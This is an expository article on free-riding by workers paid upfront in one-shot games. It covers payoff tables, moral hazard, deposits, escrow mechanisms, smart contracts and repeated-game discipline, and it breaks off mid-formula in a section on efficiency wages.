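# Free-riding under upfront payment: why a worker paid in advance chooses low effort in a one-shot game

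## The one-shot game in which the worker is paid first

Free-riding under upfront payment is a problem in game theory and labour economics that arises when one person pays another in advance for a task that takes effort, and only the payer gains from the effort. If the worker cares only about her own earnings and will never deal with the payer again, her best course is to keep the money and do as little as she can. Employers, landlords and insurers have long faced versions of this problem. Around 2010, computer scientists began studying it in crowdsourcing markets, websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk where strangers do short tasks for small sums. In *Towards Social Norm Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*, Ho, Zhang and colleagues (2012) give captioning a picture and transcribing an audio message as typical tasks. They complain both of workers who do the least they can get away with and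 of requesters who withhold pay for finished work.

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how well each player does under every combination of choices. A one-shot game is a single transaction with no effect on any later one.

### The payoff table

*Reputation-based Incentive Protocols in Crowdsourcing Applications* (Zhang and van der Schaar, 2011) states the game plainly. The preprint became a conference paper the next March (Zhang and Van der Schaar, 2012).

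A requester posts a task at a price p and must pay as soon as a worker starts it. The worker then chooses between high effort and low effort. High effort costs her c, the monetary value of her time and trouble, and solves the task, which is worth V to the requester. Low effort costs her nothing and leaves the task unsolved. Zhang and van der Schaar had in mind real websites where a requester owes money for each click that workers submit.

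Their simulations use V = 10 and p = 5, with a cost that varies but stays below the price. Setting c = 2 gives these payoffs:

| Worker's choice | Requester's payoff | Worker's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | V − p = 5 | p − c = 3 | V − c = 8 |
| Low effort | −p = −5 | p = 5 | 0 |

The price lies between the worker's cost of doing the job and the job's value to the requester, so both are better off with a paid and finished job than with no deal. Ho and colleagues impose the same ordering.

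Zhang and van der Schaar model the transaction on the gift-giving game that Johnson, Levine and Pesendorfer examined in *Evolution and information in a gift-giving game* (2001). The comparison fits because effort, like a gift, burdens the giver and benefits the receiver.

### Why low effort is the dominant strategy

A strategy is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the other player does. If the requester has paid, the worker gets p − c from high effort and p from low effort, so low effort leaves her better off by c. In the example, she gets 5 instead of 3. If the requester has not paid, she gets −c from high effort and 0 from low effort, so the difference is again c. As long as c is above zero, low effort is strictly better in both cases and is therefore strictly dominant.

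The price appears in both of the worker's payoffs, so it cancels. At p = 5 she gets 3 if she works and 5 if she shirks. At p = 9 she gets 7 or 9, so she still gains 2 by shirking. At the higher price, the requester stands to gain only 1 if she works honestly and to lose 9 if she does nothing. Paying more therefore increases his possible loss without giving her any more reason to work. V does not appear in her payoffs, so her choice is the same whether the task is worth 10 or 10,000.

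This cancellation comes from measuring effort in money, but the conclusion does not depend on it. In the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, Rasmusen (2005) writes the worker's utility as a general function U(e, w) that falls with effort e and rises with the wage w. For any fixed w, U is highest where e is lowest. The worker therefore chooses the least effort whether she finds effort more or less unpleasant as she gets richer. The result fails only if effort is no burden. At c = 0 she is indifferent between effort levels, and a worker who enjoys doing the task well has a negative c and does it well for its own sake.

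### The welfare gap

When the worker makes high effort, the two payoffs sum to (V − p) + (p − c) = V − c, which is 8. With low effort, they sum to −p + p = 0. The price cancels in both sums because it is a transfer from one player to the other. The difference between the sums, V − c = 8, is the welfare gap, the surplus lost when the worker makes low effort. Zhang and van der Schaar measure their proposals against V − c and call it the Pareto efficient outcome, meaning one from which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

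Once the requester has paid the worker 5, a switch from low to high effort gains the requester 10 but loses the worker 2. Both would gain from the switch if the requester added a bonus of, say, 4 for good work, which would leave the requester with 1 instead of −5 and the worker with 7 instead of 5. Any bonus between 2 and 10 would make both better off, but the game does not allow a bonus that depends on the work.

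The gap arises because the worker bears all of c and receives none of V. If she were doing the job for herself, she would weigh 10 against 2 and do it. Economists call this moral hazard, a problem in which one party's costly action affects another, who cannot contract on it. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced it to information, since a contract cannot govern an action that the other side cannot observe. Rasmusen emphasizes the missing sanction. He explains the term, which comes from insurance, as the danger that a person restrained only by her morals will not behave as she ought. *Rating Protocol Design for Extortion and Cooperation in the Crowdsourcing Contest Dilemma* (2017) gives a similar explanation for a crowdsourcing game in which workers also take the payment and make a low effort. It attributes their conduct mainly to the absence of punishment, and adds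 that doing as asked brings them no immediate benefit.

Websites usually take a cut of the price, but this doesn't change how much the worker gains from choosing low effort. Zhang and van der Schaar give the worker a share λ of the price and the site the rest. With λ = 0.8, the requester pays 5, the worker gets 4 and the site gets 1. The worker's payoff is 4 − 2 = 2 with high effort and 4 with low effort, so the difference is still c. The total payoff to all three parties is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 with high effort and −5 + 4 + 1 = 0 with low effort. Excluding the site's revenue lowers the totals to 7 and −1, which still differ by 8. A fee can still do harm, because a worker who intends to do the job needs λp to be at least c, which here requires a λ of at least 0.4. The site collects its 1 when the transaction begins, even if no work follows, so it loses nothing on a single bad transaction.

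### If the requester can refuse to pay

In the table above the requester has no choice. Zhang and van der Schaar also consider a version in which he has one. With the same numbers, and his payoff written first, it looks like this:

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Requester pays | 5, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Requester does not pay | 10, −2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the employer moves first and the worker sees whether he has paid. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out what the last player will do and then stepping back to the move before. The worker moves last, and she chooses low effort in both cases, since it gives her 5 instead of 3 if he has paid and 0 instead of −2 if he has not. The employer can foresee this, so he expects −5 if he pays and 0 if he doesn't. He therefore keeps his money, the worker doesn't do the task, and the total surplus is 0.

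Rasmusen reaches the same result with an employer who can offer only a flat wage. The worker would accept any nonnegative wage and then do nothing, so the employer offers zero. Ho and colleagues reach it with a game in which the worker and the requester in effect choose at the same time. They reason that judging the work takes longer than deciding on payment, so the requester must decide whether to pay before he knows the quality of the work. Low effort and no payment is then the only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because both players would prefer payoffs of 5 and 3 to 0 and 0, but self-interest leads them to the worse outcome.

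The order of moves does change the requester's motive for withholding payment. When both players choose at once, he is tempted too, because getting the work free is worth 10 to him and paying for it leaves him 5. When he must pay before any work begins, he would gladly do so if he could rely on the worker, and he holds back only to protect himself. *The Trust Paradox* (James, 2001) examines trust through a one-sided variation of the prisoner's dilemma, a fair name for this game because only the player who moves second is tempted.

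The surplus can therefore be zero in two ways. If the requester pays and the worker shirks, the requester loses 5, the worker gains 5, and the requester has someone to complain about. If the requester refuses to pay, neither loses anything they had, but a job worth 8 to the two of them together is never done. That loss is hard to see because the task is never posted, so the platform has no record of bad work or an angry requester. An investigator looking for shirkers would find none and might conclude that all was well. Shirking can be observed only if a requester pays even though backward induction implies he shouldn't, perhaps because the site's rules require him to or because he expects more effort from workers than the theory predicts.

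### Early payment and unconditional payment

The worker shirks because her pay doesn't depend on her effort, and paying her later doesn't change this. Suppose the requester promises her 5 at the end of the month, and a court will make him pay it regardless of what she has done. Her payoffs are still p − c if she works and p if she shirks, so she shirks. Rasmusen's version of the game, Production Game III, has no advance, only a wage that depends on neither effort nor output. Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2005), in *Fairness and Contract Design*, call this sort of arrangement a "trust contract". The employer offers an unconditional wage and asks for a certain effort in return, which nobody can enforce. A purely self-interested worker ignores the request and makes the minimum effort.

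Early payment is not always unconditional. If the requester could take the 5 back from a worker who did nothing, she would get 0 from low effort and 3 from high effort, so she would do the job. But money paid early is usually hard to recover, which makes the payment unconditional in practice. Much the same is true when the requester pays on delivery but before he has had time to check the work, the situation that Ho and colleagues describe. If he can check the work first and withhold pay at will, the game is different and carries the risk of false reporting, in which he claims that good work was bad.

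The game applies even if the requester can see that the worker has done nothing. Rasmusen points out that a court must be able to see it too, and that no court will in practice enforce a client's promise to pay a barber $50 for an especially good haircut and $10 for any other. In Fehr and colleagues' set-up, both sides observe the effort, but the courts can verify it only if the employer has invested in a means of checking, and even then imperfectly. Pay can therefore be independent of results when the action is unobservable, as in Holmstrom, when everyone can see it but no one can prove it, or when it can be proved but the money is gone and the worker is not worth suing.

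### Several effort levels, and low effort that costs something

Effort in real work comes in degrees, and Zhang and van der Schaar remark that their framework can include several levels of effort without any change to the analysis. Because p is fixed, the worker maximizes p − c(e) by choosing the level of effort with the lowest c(e).

The size of the loss depends on the payoffs. In the design that Fehr and colleagues used for their experiments, effort runs from 1 to 10, each level is worth 10 to the employer, and the worker's cost rises from 0 at level 1 to 20 at level 10. Full effort would produce a surplus of 100 − 20 = 80. A self-interested worker on a fixed wage chooses level 1, which produces a surplus of only 10, so 70, or seven-eighths of the possible surplus, is lost. The two can still trade at a low wage in this design, because even minimum effort is worth something to the employer.

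Rasmusen gives an example in which effort, e, can take any value from zero upward. Output is 100 × log(1 + e) and, in one variant, effort costs the worker e². The efficient level of effort is about 6.59, which yields a surplus of roughly 159. A worker on a flat wage chooses zero effort, even though the first unit would cost her 1 and produce about 69.

Low effort may also have a small cost, if the worker has to click through a form or type in some answer to collect her money. Ho and colleagues set this cost at zero and note that the choice doesn't affect their analysis, which depends only on the difference between the two effort costs. If the cost is 0.5 instead, the worker compares a payoff of 3 from high effort with 4.5 from low effort, and shirks. The welfare gap narrows to 7.5 if the careless work is worth 1 to the requester, because low effort then yields a surplus of 0.5. It widens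 to 8.5 if the work is worth nothing, because the worker bears a cost of 0.5 without producing any value.

Backward induction also leads to a slightly different outcome. A requester who expects careless work worth 1 will pay up to 1 for it, and the worker will accept anything above 0.5, so the two still trade careless work at a low price, between 0.5 and 1.

### Who takes the advance

Paying in advance affects who accepts the task as well as how they behave. Consider another worker, for whom the task would cost 7. If the requester paid 5 only for finished work, she would lose 2 by doing it, so she would decline. If the requester pays the 5 in advance, she accepts with no intention of working. Someone who lacks the skill to do the task would also accept, at any price above zero. In Ho and colleagues' model, workers whose costs are too high for the price stay in the market and always make low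 effort, so their behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a malicious user who would not work under any incentive.

An employer who pays a stranger in advance faces both moral hazard and adverse selection. Rasmusen distinguishes them by what the parties know when they agree. If the employer knows the worker's ability but cannot see her effort, the problem is moral hazard. If the worker knows her ability from the start and the employer does not, the problem is adverse selection, which arises from the kind of person who accepts the contract.

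In the strict one-shot game, selection does not change the amount of work, because everyone who accepts the money shirks. It matters once some workers do the job after being paid in advance. A requester who pays 5 for a chance at 10 breaks even when half of the workers he pays deliver. If the offer also attracts people who never meant to work, the share who deliver drops below half and he does better to stop paying.

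Selection also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Fehr and colleagues warn that when people choose their own contracts, poor work under a contract may reflect its effect on workers or just the kind of workers it attracts. In their own experiments, they matched employers and workers at random so that they could observe the same people under different contracts.

### Where the word "free-riding" comes from

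Zhang and van der Schaar took the word "free-riding" from research on peer-to-peer file sharing, in which users download files from one another's computers. They cite *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004), which models users who decide whether to contribute by comparing the current cost of contributing with their own willingness to contribute. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) defines free-riders as users who try to benefit from others' resources without offering their own in exchange.

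Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, sampled the network's messages over 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of sharing hosts returned nearly half of all responses. By 2005, free-riders made up 85% of Gnutella's users, according to a measurement that Feldman and Chuang report.

A shared library of files is close to the textbook case of free-riding, which concerns a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a group in which each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably loses more than she gains by contributing, and one member's decision has little effect on the rest. In the game between requester and worker, the worker also loses more than she gains by making an effort, but the game is otherwise rather different. She is paid in cash and gets no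 share in anything a group has made. The loss from low effort falls on one known person, the requester. The worker's effort also decides the entire outcome, whereas a single Gnutella user's files hardly matter.

David Hume, whom the encyclopedia quotes, thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow because each would see that the whole project would fail if he didn't do his part, whereas a thousand people could never manage it. The worker is like one of the two neighbours, since nothing gets done without her. But this doesn't stop her from shirking, because she has already been paid.

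An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry made the stricter claim that when two people are able to settle jointly whether to cooperate, neither can free-ride unless the other is in effect an altruist. A requester who pays in advance and gets nothing back acts like an altruist, whatever his motives.

### The assumptions in dispute

Rasmusen observes that when an employer has nothing on which to condition the wage, no contract, however carefully drafted, can solve the problem. Any solution must come from reputation, repeated dealings, or morality. James sorts the possible solutions similarly, into explicit contracts, implicit contracts, repetition, and a change in the players' preferences. Each remedy removes an assumption of the dominance proof.

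The proof assumes that pay does not depend on results, that the transaction does not affect later ones, and that the worker cares only about money. *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (2010) disputes the first assumption for most crowdsourcing, on the grounds that buyers can usually see the output and reject bad work. Zhang and van der Schaar keep the upfront payment but drop the second, letting a worker's past conduct decide whether she gets further tasks. Fehr and colleagues doubt the third, since some people may answer a generous wage with more than the minimum effort.

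Low effort is worth 2 more to the worker than high effort, so any deterrent, whether a cut in pay, the loss of later jobs or a bad conscience, must lower her payoff from low effort by more than 2 to change her choice. The reduction need not be close to the 5 she received or the 10 the requester went without.

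## First view: pay must be tied to results

The dominance proof assumes that the worker's pay does not depend on what she does. The first view is that her pay should depend on it. On this view, promises and good intentions do not produce effort, so a requester who wants the job done must make sure the worker loses money if she doesn't do it.

### Hobbes on the party who performs first

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of this view in 1651, in the *Leviathan* chapter "Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts". He calls a bargain a covenant when one party delivers now and trusts the other to deliver later. Payment in advance is a covenant in this sense, with the requester delivering first. Hobbes writes that if no common power can compel both parties to perform, whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because words are too weak to restrain ambition,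 avarice and anger.

Hobbes thinks a worker paid in advance has a duty to do the work, because someone who makes a promise in return for a benefit already received is bound by it. Likewise, a prisoner of war whose captors trust him to pay a ransom has a duty to pay it. But Hobbes doubts that the duty will move people to act. He thinks a bond gets its strength from "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture". Pride in appearing above breaking one's word can also support it, but he thinks such pride is too rare to count on, especially among people pursuing wealth.

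The remaining motive is fear, so Hobbes's remedy is a common power strong enough to force people to keep their agreements. Once that power exists, the party who agreed to go first no longer has good reason to hold back. The threat therefore helps the worker as well as the requester, because without it he wouldn't pay her and she wouldn't get the job.

A ransom either arrives or it doesn't, and a court can easily tell which. Effort is harder to establish.

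### What a contract can do when effort is hidden

Holmstrom notes that if the employer can observe what the worker does, a "forcing contract" that penalizes the wrong action solves the problem. Usually the employer cannot observe this, or doing so would cost too much. The contract must then tie pay to something that effort influences but does not fully determine.

Holmstrom's example is a machine repairer whose effort sets the average time before the machine next breaks down. The repairer dislikes both effort and risk. If the owner could observe effort, the efficient contract would pay a flat 1/4 for an effort of 1. If he sees only how long the machine ran, x, the best contract pays (1/4 + x/2)² and gets an effort of 1/2. Holmstrom's measure of the two parties' combined welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16. A flat wage with no check on effort would get no effort, so tying pay to results recovers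 much of the welfare that would be lost when effort is hidden. The rest is lost because the repairer has to bear some of the risk that the machine breaks down early by chance.

His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), reduces the problem to a choice between high and low effort. An employer who is content with low effort needs only a fixed payment. One who wants high effort should set the pay s(x) for each result x so that

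1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)].

Here u is the worker's utility from money, and f_L(x) and f_H(x) are the probabilities of result x under low and high effort. Both λ and μ are positive constants, where λ reflects the need to attract the worker and μ reflects the need to motivate her. For a worker who dislikes risk, the left side rises with pay, so she should earn more the more likely the result is under high effort relative to low effort.

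Suppose the only result is a pass or fail on a check that fails 90% of shirkers and 5% of honest workers. After a fail, f_L/f_H is 0.9/0.05 = 18 and the bracket is −17. After a pass, the ratio is about 0.11 and the bracket is about 0.89. The best contract therefore cuts pay sharply after a fail and raises it slightly after a pass.

Pay depends on the result only because the result is evidence of effort. Extra information therefore improves the contract if and only if it adds evidence of effort that the result does not provide. Holmström illustrates this with burglary insurance. If a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes, the householder should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest of the loss. Similarly, a record of the worker's hours is useless to a requester who can already infer from the finished job everything the record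 would show about effort.

### How large a deposit must be

A simple contract of this kind adds a deposit to the advance. The requester pays the worker 5 at the start, and she puts down a sum D, which she forfeits if a check goes against her. Let q be the probability that a shirker loses the deposit and r the probability that an honest worker loses it by mistake. She expects p − c − rD from high effort and p − qD from low effort, so she works if

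(q − r)D ≥ c.

The price cancels, as it did in the dominance proof. With c = 2, q = 0.9 and r = 0.05, D must be at least 2/0.85, or about 2.35, which is less than half the price. At that minimum, an honest worker loses only about 0.12 per job on average to mistakes.

A poor check can make an honest worker unwilling to post the deposit. If the check catches 30% of shirkers and wrongly fails 20% of honest workers, D must be 20. An honest worker then expects to lose 4 of it by mistake, which is more than the 3 she would clear on the job, so she turns the job down. A deposit can both motivate her and be acceptable to her only if q/r is at least p/(p − c), which here is 5/3. The requester could get her to accept by offering a higher price, and he could afford one if he kept forfeited deposits. But he would then profit whenever she failed a check, so she would have reason to distrust his checks.

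The worker's wealth also limits the remedy. Holmstrom points out that it sets a minimum on what any contract can pay her. If she can put down only 1, no check is good enough, because the condition requires q − r to be 2 and it cannot exceed 1.

Checks also cost money. If each costs 4, checking every job uses up half the surplus of 8. The requester can save by inspecting one job in ten and asking for a larger deposit. The chance of losing the deposit then falls to 0.09 for a shirker and 0.005 for an honest worker, so D rises to about 23.5. Mistakes still cost the honest worker about 0.12 per job on average, but now as a loss of 23.5 once in every 200 jobs. A worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay for that, much as the repairer does.

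Even an accurate check covers only what it measures. A transcriber who forfeits her deposit for missing words will get the words right but may neglect the punctuation. Holmström, who did much to develop the theory, concedes this danger in his lecture. As a young planner at a Finnish conglomerate, he proposed market-like incentives for its factories, and he now considers the proposal a failure. He also cites Wells Fargo, where strong incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts to raise their bonuses. He concludes that within firms it is typically best to avoid strong financial incentives, and sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. This conclusion applies less to a short task with one clear output than to a manager's job.

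### Paying after completion

A requester who distrusts advance payment might pay at the end instead. He then moves last, and refusing to pay leaves him 5 better off whether or not the worker has done the job, so refusing is his dominant strategy. If she has done the job, he can just claim that the work was bad. She foresees this, so she does no work.

*Keep Your Promise* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2015) treats free-riding and false reporting as a pair because whichever side completes its part of the bargain first can be cheated by the other. (This Zhang is not van der Schaar's co-author.)

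Moving the payment to the end also makes the temptation to cheat larger. A worker who shirks after an advance saves her cost of effort, 2, whereas a requester who refuses to pay for good work saves the whole price, 5. She accepts the job only if the price exceeds her cost, so he always has more to gain from cheating than she had. He could reduce his temptation by paying 3 at the start and 2 on completion. A final payment of 2 is the least that would give her a reason to work if she trusted him to make it, but in a one-shot game he would still keep it.

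If neither sees the other's move before choosing, both temptations apply at once, and the two again face the prisoner's dilemma that Ho and colleagues described.

### Escrow

Under escrow, the requester gives up the money before the worker gets it. He hands 5 to a third party before she starts, and the third party passes it on to her if a stated condition holds and otherwise returns it to him. She knows the money exists and that he can't disappear with it, and he knows she can't collect it just by accepting the job.

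The condition has to depend on somebody's judgement of the work. If the requester alone decides, he still gains 5 by calling good work bad. If the worker alone decides, she has in effect received an unconditional advance. An escrow agent who cannot judge the work therefore needs some other way to find out what happened.

Zhang and colleagues designed two mechanisms for this purpose. EFF is meant to eliminate free-riding and false reporting, and DFF is meant to discourage them. Both work within a single transaction. The designers distrust reputation systems, which assume that people are patient and will stay on the platform, because a dishonest user can join, cheat for a large reward and leave.

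### EFF: two reports and an arbitrator

In EFF, an auction first matches requesters with workers and sets the prices. Suppose the price is 5 and the platform takes no fee. Suppose also that an arbitrator would charge 1 to determine whether the worker did the job, and that the penalty for not doing it is a tenth of the price.

Before work begins, the requester deposits 6, which covers the price of 5 and the arbitrator's fee of 1. The worker deposits 1.5, which covers a penalty of 0.5 and the same fee. She then decides whether to do the job. Afterwards each party reports that the task is complete or incomplete, without seeing the other's report. If the reports agree, the platform accepts them. If they differ, it calls the arbitrator and takes the fee from whoever lied. If the task is ruled complete, the worker gets the 5. If it is ruled incomplete, the requester gets his 5 back and the worker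 loses 0.5. Both parties then get back the rest of their deposits.

The payoffs, with the requester's first, are these:

| Requester's report / worker's report | Task done | Task not done |
|---|---|---|
| Complete / complete | 5, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Incomplete / complete | 4, 3 | 0, −1.5 |
| Complete / incomplete | 5, 2 | −1, −0.5 |
| Incomplete / incomplete | 10, −2.5 | 0, −0.5 |

If the worker has done the task, she does better to report it complete whatever the requester reports, since she gets 3 instead of 2 or −2.5. The requester knows this, so he tells the truth, which gives him 5 instead of the 4 he would get by lying. If she has not done the task, he does better to report it incomplete whatever she reports, and she then loses less by admitting it. She therefore expects 3 from working and −0.5 from shirking, so she works.

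Zhang and colleagues prove that this is the only outcome in which each party's choice is best at every stage of the game. Nobody lies in this outcome, so the arbitrator never acts and the fee stays unspent. Zhang and colleagues also prove that nobody gains by misstating a bid in the auction, that the platform never loses money on a transaction, and that a computer can run the procedure quickly.

The proof assumes that the arbitrator is always right, that nobody could honestly dispute whether the task is complete, that the worker is able to do it, and that the parties do not collude. Suppose instead that the arbitrator wrongly sides with a lying requester with probability ε. The requester then expects 4 + 6ε from calling good work bad and 5 from telling the truth, so he lies once ε exceeds one-sixth. A higher fee makes lying riskier. At the fee of 10 that Zhang and colleagues use in their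 simulations, the arbitrator could be wrong almost two times in three before the requester gained by lying. But the worker would then have to deposit 10.5 to take a job that pays 5, and she would lose the whole deposit if she was honest and the arbitrator got it wrong.

### DFF: two reports and no arbitrator

DFF is for cases without an arbitrator, and instead punishes one kind of disagreement between the requester and the worker. With Zhang and colleagues' simulation settings and a price of 5, the requester deposits 8 and the worker 3.5. If both report the task complete, the requester pays the worker 5. If both report it incomplete, the requester pays nothing and the worker loses 0.5. If the requester reports it complete and the worker reports it incomplete, the requester pays 5, the worker loses 0.5, and the platform keeps the money. If the requester reports it incomplete and the worker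 reports it complete, both lose their whole deposits to the platform.

| Requester's report / worker's report | Task done | Task not done |
|---|---|---|
| Complete / complete | 5, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Incomplete / complete | 2, −5.5 | −8, −3.5 |
| Complete / incomplete | 5, −2.5 | −5, −0.5 |
| Incomplete / incomplete | 10, −2.5 | 0, −0.5 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that DFF is "semi-truthful", meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. If the worker has done the job and says so, the requester gets 5 by telling the truth and 2 by lying. If the worker has not done the job and the requester says so, the worker loses 0.5 by admitting it and 3.5 by denying it.

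The guarantee is weaker than EFF's because the platform has no independent source of facts. By the time the parties report, the worker has already done the work or not, and the payments depend only on the reports. Each party does best by matching the report they expect from the other, even if it is false. For example, if the worker has done nothing but the requester expects her to claim that she did the work, he loses 5 by agreeing with her and 8 by telling the truth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a worker who shirks can gain by lying if the requester lies too, and that an honest requester can lose money to a worker who lies.

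They nevertheless describe honest work as the unique equilibrium of the whole game. This assumes that each party expects the other to be honest, but their payoffs also allow a worse equilibrium. If both always report that the task is complete, neither gains by changing a report. The worker then gets 3 for doing the task and 5 for not doing it, so he doesn't do it, just as in the original game of upfront payment. DFF can support honest dealing between people who already expect it, but it doesn't give them a reason to expect it.

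### Smart contracts

Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have tried to automate escrow with smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that a network of computers runs on a blockchain, a shared public record. It can hold a requester's money and release it according to rules that neither side can change once the job starts.

Tying pay to results works well when a program can test the condition for payment. In *Yotta* (2025), a scheme for trading data, the buyer deposits the payment in a contract. The contract pays the seller if she supplies a key that unlocks the encrypted item and matches a stored digital fingerprint, and refunds the buyer after a deadline if she does not. *SoK* (2026) tests an escrow contract on the task of computing such a fingerprint for a document. The evaluating program checks the answer by computing the fingerprint again, a method that would not work for a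 task like captioning a picture.

*ZebraLancer*, by Lu, Tang and Wang (2018), applies the idea to crowdsourcing. The requester deposits his whole budget in a blockchain contract, along with his rule for paying workers. Workers encrypt their answers because anyone can read the blockchain, and a free-rider could otherwise copy an answer and submit it as her own. The requester decrypts the answers on his own computer, calculates each worker's pay, and sends the contract a payment instruction with a cryptographic proof that he followed the rule. The proof reveals nothing about the answers. If no valid instruction arrives by the deadline, the contract divides the budget equally among the workers, so the requester gains nothing by failing to send one.

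This is a strong defence against false reporting. On a test network, Lu and colleagues ran image-labelling tasks with between 3 and 11 workers, and the contract could check each proof in under 20 milliseconds. But the contract counts whichever answer most workers gave as correct. Suppose three workers are each offered 5 to label a photograph of a dog, and two of them type "cat" without looking at it. Under this rule, those two collect 5 each and the worker who looked gets nothing. Lu and colleagues leave collusion among workers outside the scope of their design, remarking that it isn't clear how to handle it even with a trusted platform.

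Wu, Düdder and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain-Based Reliable and Privacy-Aware Crowdsourcing with Truth and Fairness Assurance*, criticize earlier contracts for either making only simple checks on data or needing costly proofs, and majority voting for ignoring differences in workers' reliability. In their system, the requester gives more weight to workers whose answers have been closer to the estimated truth. A group of workers verifies the requester's calculation without seeing the data, which catches deliberate miscalculation. The estimate of the truth, however, still comes from the workers' answers.

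*A Decentralized Task Validation Protocol for Blockchain-Based Crowdsourcing Using Smart Contracts* (Alipour Shahraki and Noorbehbahani, 2025) describes a more recent design that uses human judges. The requester locks the reward in a contract, and the worker locks a deposit that goes to the requester if the worker abandons the job. When the worker finishes, she records a fingerprint of her work so that she cannot alter it later. The system then picks evaluators at random from other users. They mark tasks such as image labelling right or wrong, and score a promotional video from 0 to 100. According to the paper, the system keeps its integrity even when dishonest evaluators hold up to 49% of the total reputation.

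The contract in this design holds the money, picks the evaluators and counts their verdicts, but people decide whether the video is any good. Evaluating takes effort too, and an evaluator who scores at random is shirking just like a worker who puts in low effort. The design tries to keep evaluators honest by adjusting their reputations, so it relies partly on the prospect of future work, not on results alone. *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (2026) likewise has a smart contract hold disputed funds until the parties agree or a competent decision-maker rules, so it still needs an arbitrator when they disagree.

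### Paying workers for answers that agree

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, because the requester hired a crowd to avoid judging thousands of images himself. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, show how he can still reward effort by comparing workers' answers with one another.

Rewarding agreement alone would fail, since workers who call every image clean always agree. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. A worker scores 1 if her answer matches another worker's on the same image and 0 if it doesn't. The payment rule then subtracts the rate at which the two would match if each answered at random with her usual frequencies, which it estimates from their answers to other images.

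Suppose half of the images contain adult content and a worker who looks at an image classifies it correctly 90% of the time. Two workers who both look agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Subtracting the 0.5 expected by chance gives an average score of 0.32. If one of them answers without looking, her answers are unrelated to the other's and the average score is 0. If everybody calls every image clean, they always agree, but the agreement expected by chance is also 1, so the score is again 0. If effort costs a worker 2 per image, the requester must pay at least 2/0.32 = 6.25 per point to cover it.

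Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for everyone to work hard and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays the workers more, provided they treat all tasks alike. Equilibria without effort remain, because a worker gains nothing by looking at the images if nobody else does. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose mixing in a few trusted raters, whom the payment rule need not identify. Any positive chance of comparison with one of them removes the equilibria in which nobody works, if the pay per point is high enough. For example, if the chance is 5% and the trusted raters are also right 90% of the time, a worker who looks when no other worker does averages only 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.016 points, so the requester must offer more than 125 per point to cover her cost of 2. At that rate, once everyone works, he pays about 40 per answer for a task worth 10 to him.

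Workers who coordinate can score even higher without effort. Suppose they agree to call an image clean if its file number is even and adult if it is odd. They always match, while chance agreement stays at 0.5, so they average 0.5 points per image instead of the 0.32 that honest work would earn. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule this out by assuming that workers don't know whose answers will be compared with theirs and can't tell tasks apart before doing them. Anonymity does little to prevent this coordination if the workers share a forum and can see each image's number.

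The requester can try to make collusion unprofitable, but that also costs money. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification*, study a requester who pays according to the quality that workers themselves report, and who sets prices and allocates tasks so that workers don't gain by lying or colluding. They find that hiring more workers can leave the requester worse off, because they have more chances to collude, which costs more to prevent.

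## Second view: future work can discipline a worker paid in advance

Most paid workers want to be hired again. The one-shot game leaves this out, so the second view holds that it misdescribes any market people return to. A requester can pay in advance and still get good work, as long as a worker who shirks loses enough future business.

### What a worker loses by shirking

Suppose a requester pays a worker 5 before each job and hires her again only if she did the last one properly. If she always works, she earns p − c = 3 in every period. If she shirks once, she saves the cost of effort, 2, and loses 3 in every later period. How heavily that loss weighs depends on her discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight she puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. She works if

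c ≤ δ(p − c)/(1 − δ).

The left side is her saving, and the right side is the discounted value of the earnings she would lose. The condition simplifies to δ ≥ c/p, where c/p is 0.4 in this example. At δ = 0.9, the future jobs are worth 27 to her today, far more than the 2 she could save.

The price affects the worker's choice here, although it cancelled out in the one-shot game. Raising it from 5 to 9 lowers the required δ from 0.4 to about 0.22, because each future job is then worth more to her. The prospect of those jobs works like a deposit, but it doesn't require her to have savings.

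For a task that takes ten minutes, δ mostly reflects the chance that the worker will be back for another, and has little to do with impatience. Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Social Norms for Online Communities*, multiply a person's patience by the probability that she stays. With a patience of 0.8 and a 10% chance of leaving each period, the weight on the future is 0.72.

Her loss also depends on where else she can work. If she could net 2 per period on another site, losing this requester would reduce her payoff by only 1 per period, and δ would have to be at least two-thirds. If she could immediately find an equally good job, she would lose nothing by shirking, however patient she was.

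### Efficiency wages

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, built a theory of unemployment on this point. Their employers cannot observe effort without cost. They pay a wage that does not vary with effort and fire anyone they catch shirking. A worker then makes the effort if

w ≥ e + rU + (r + b)e/q,

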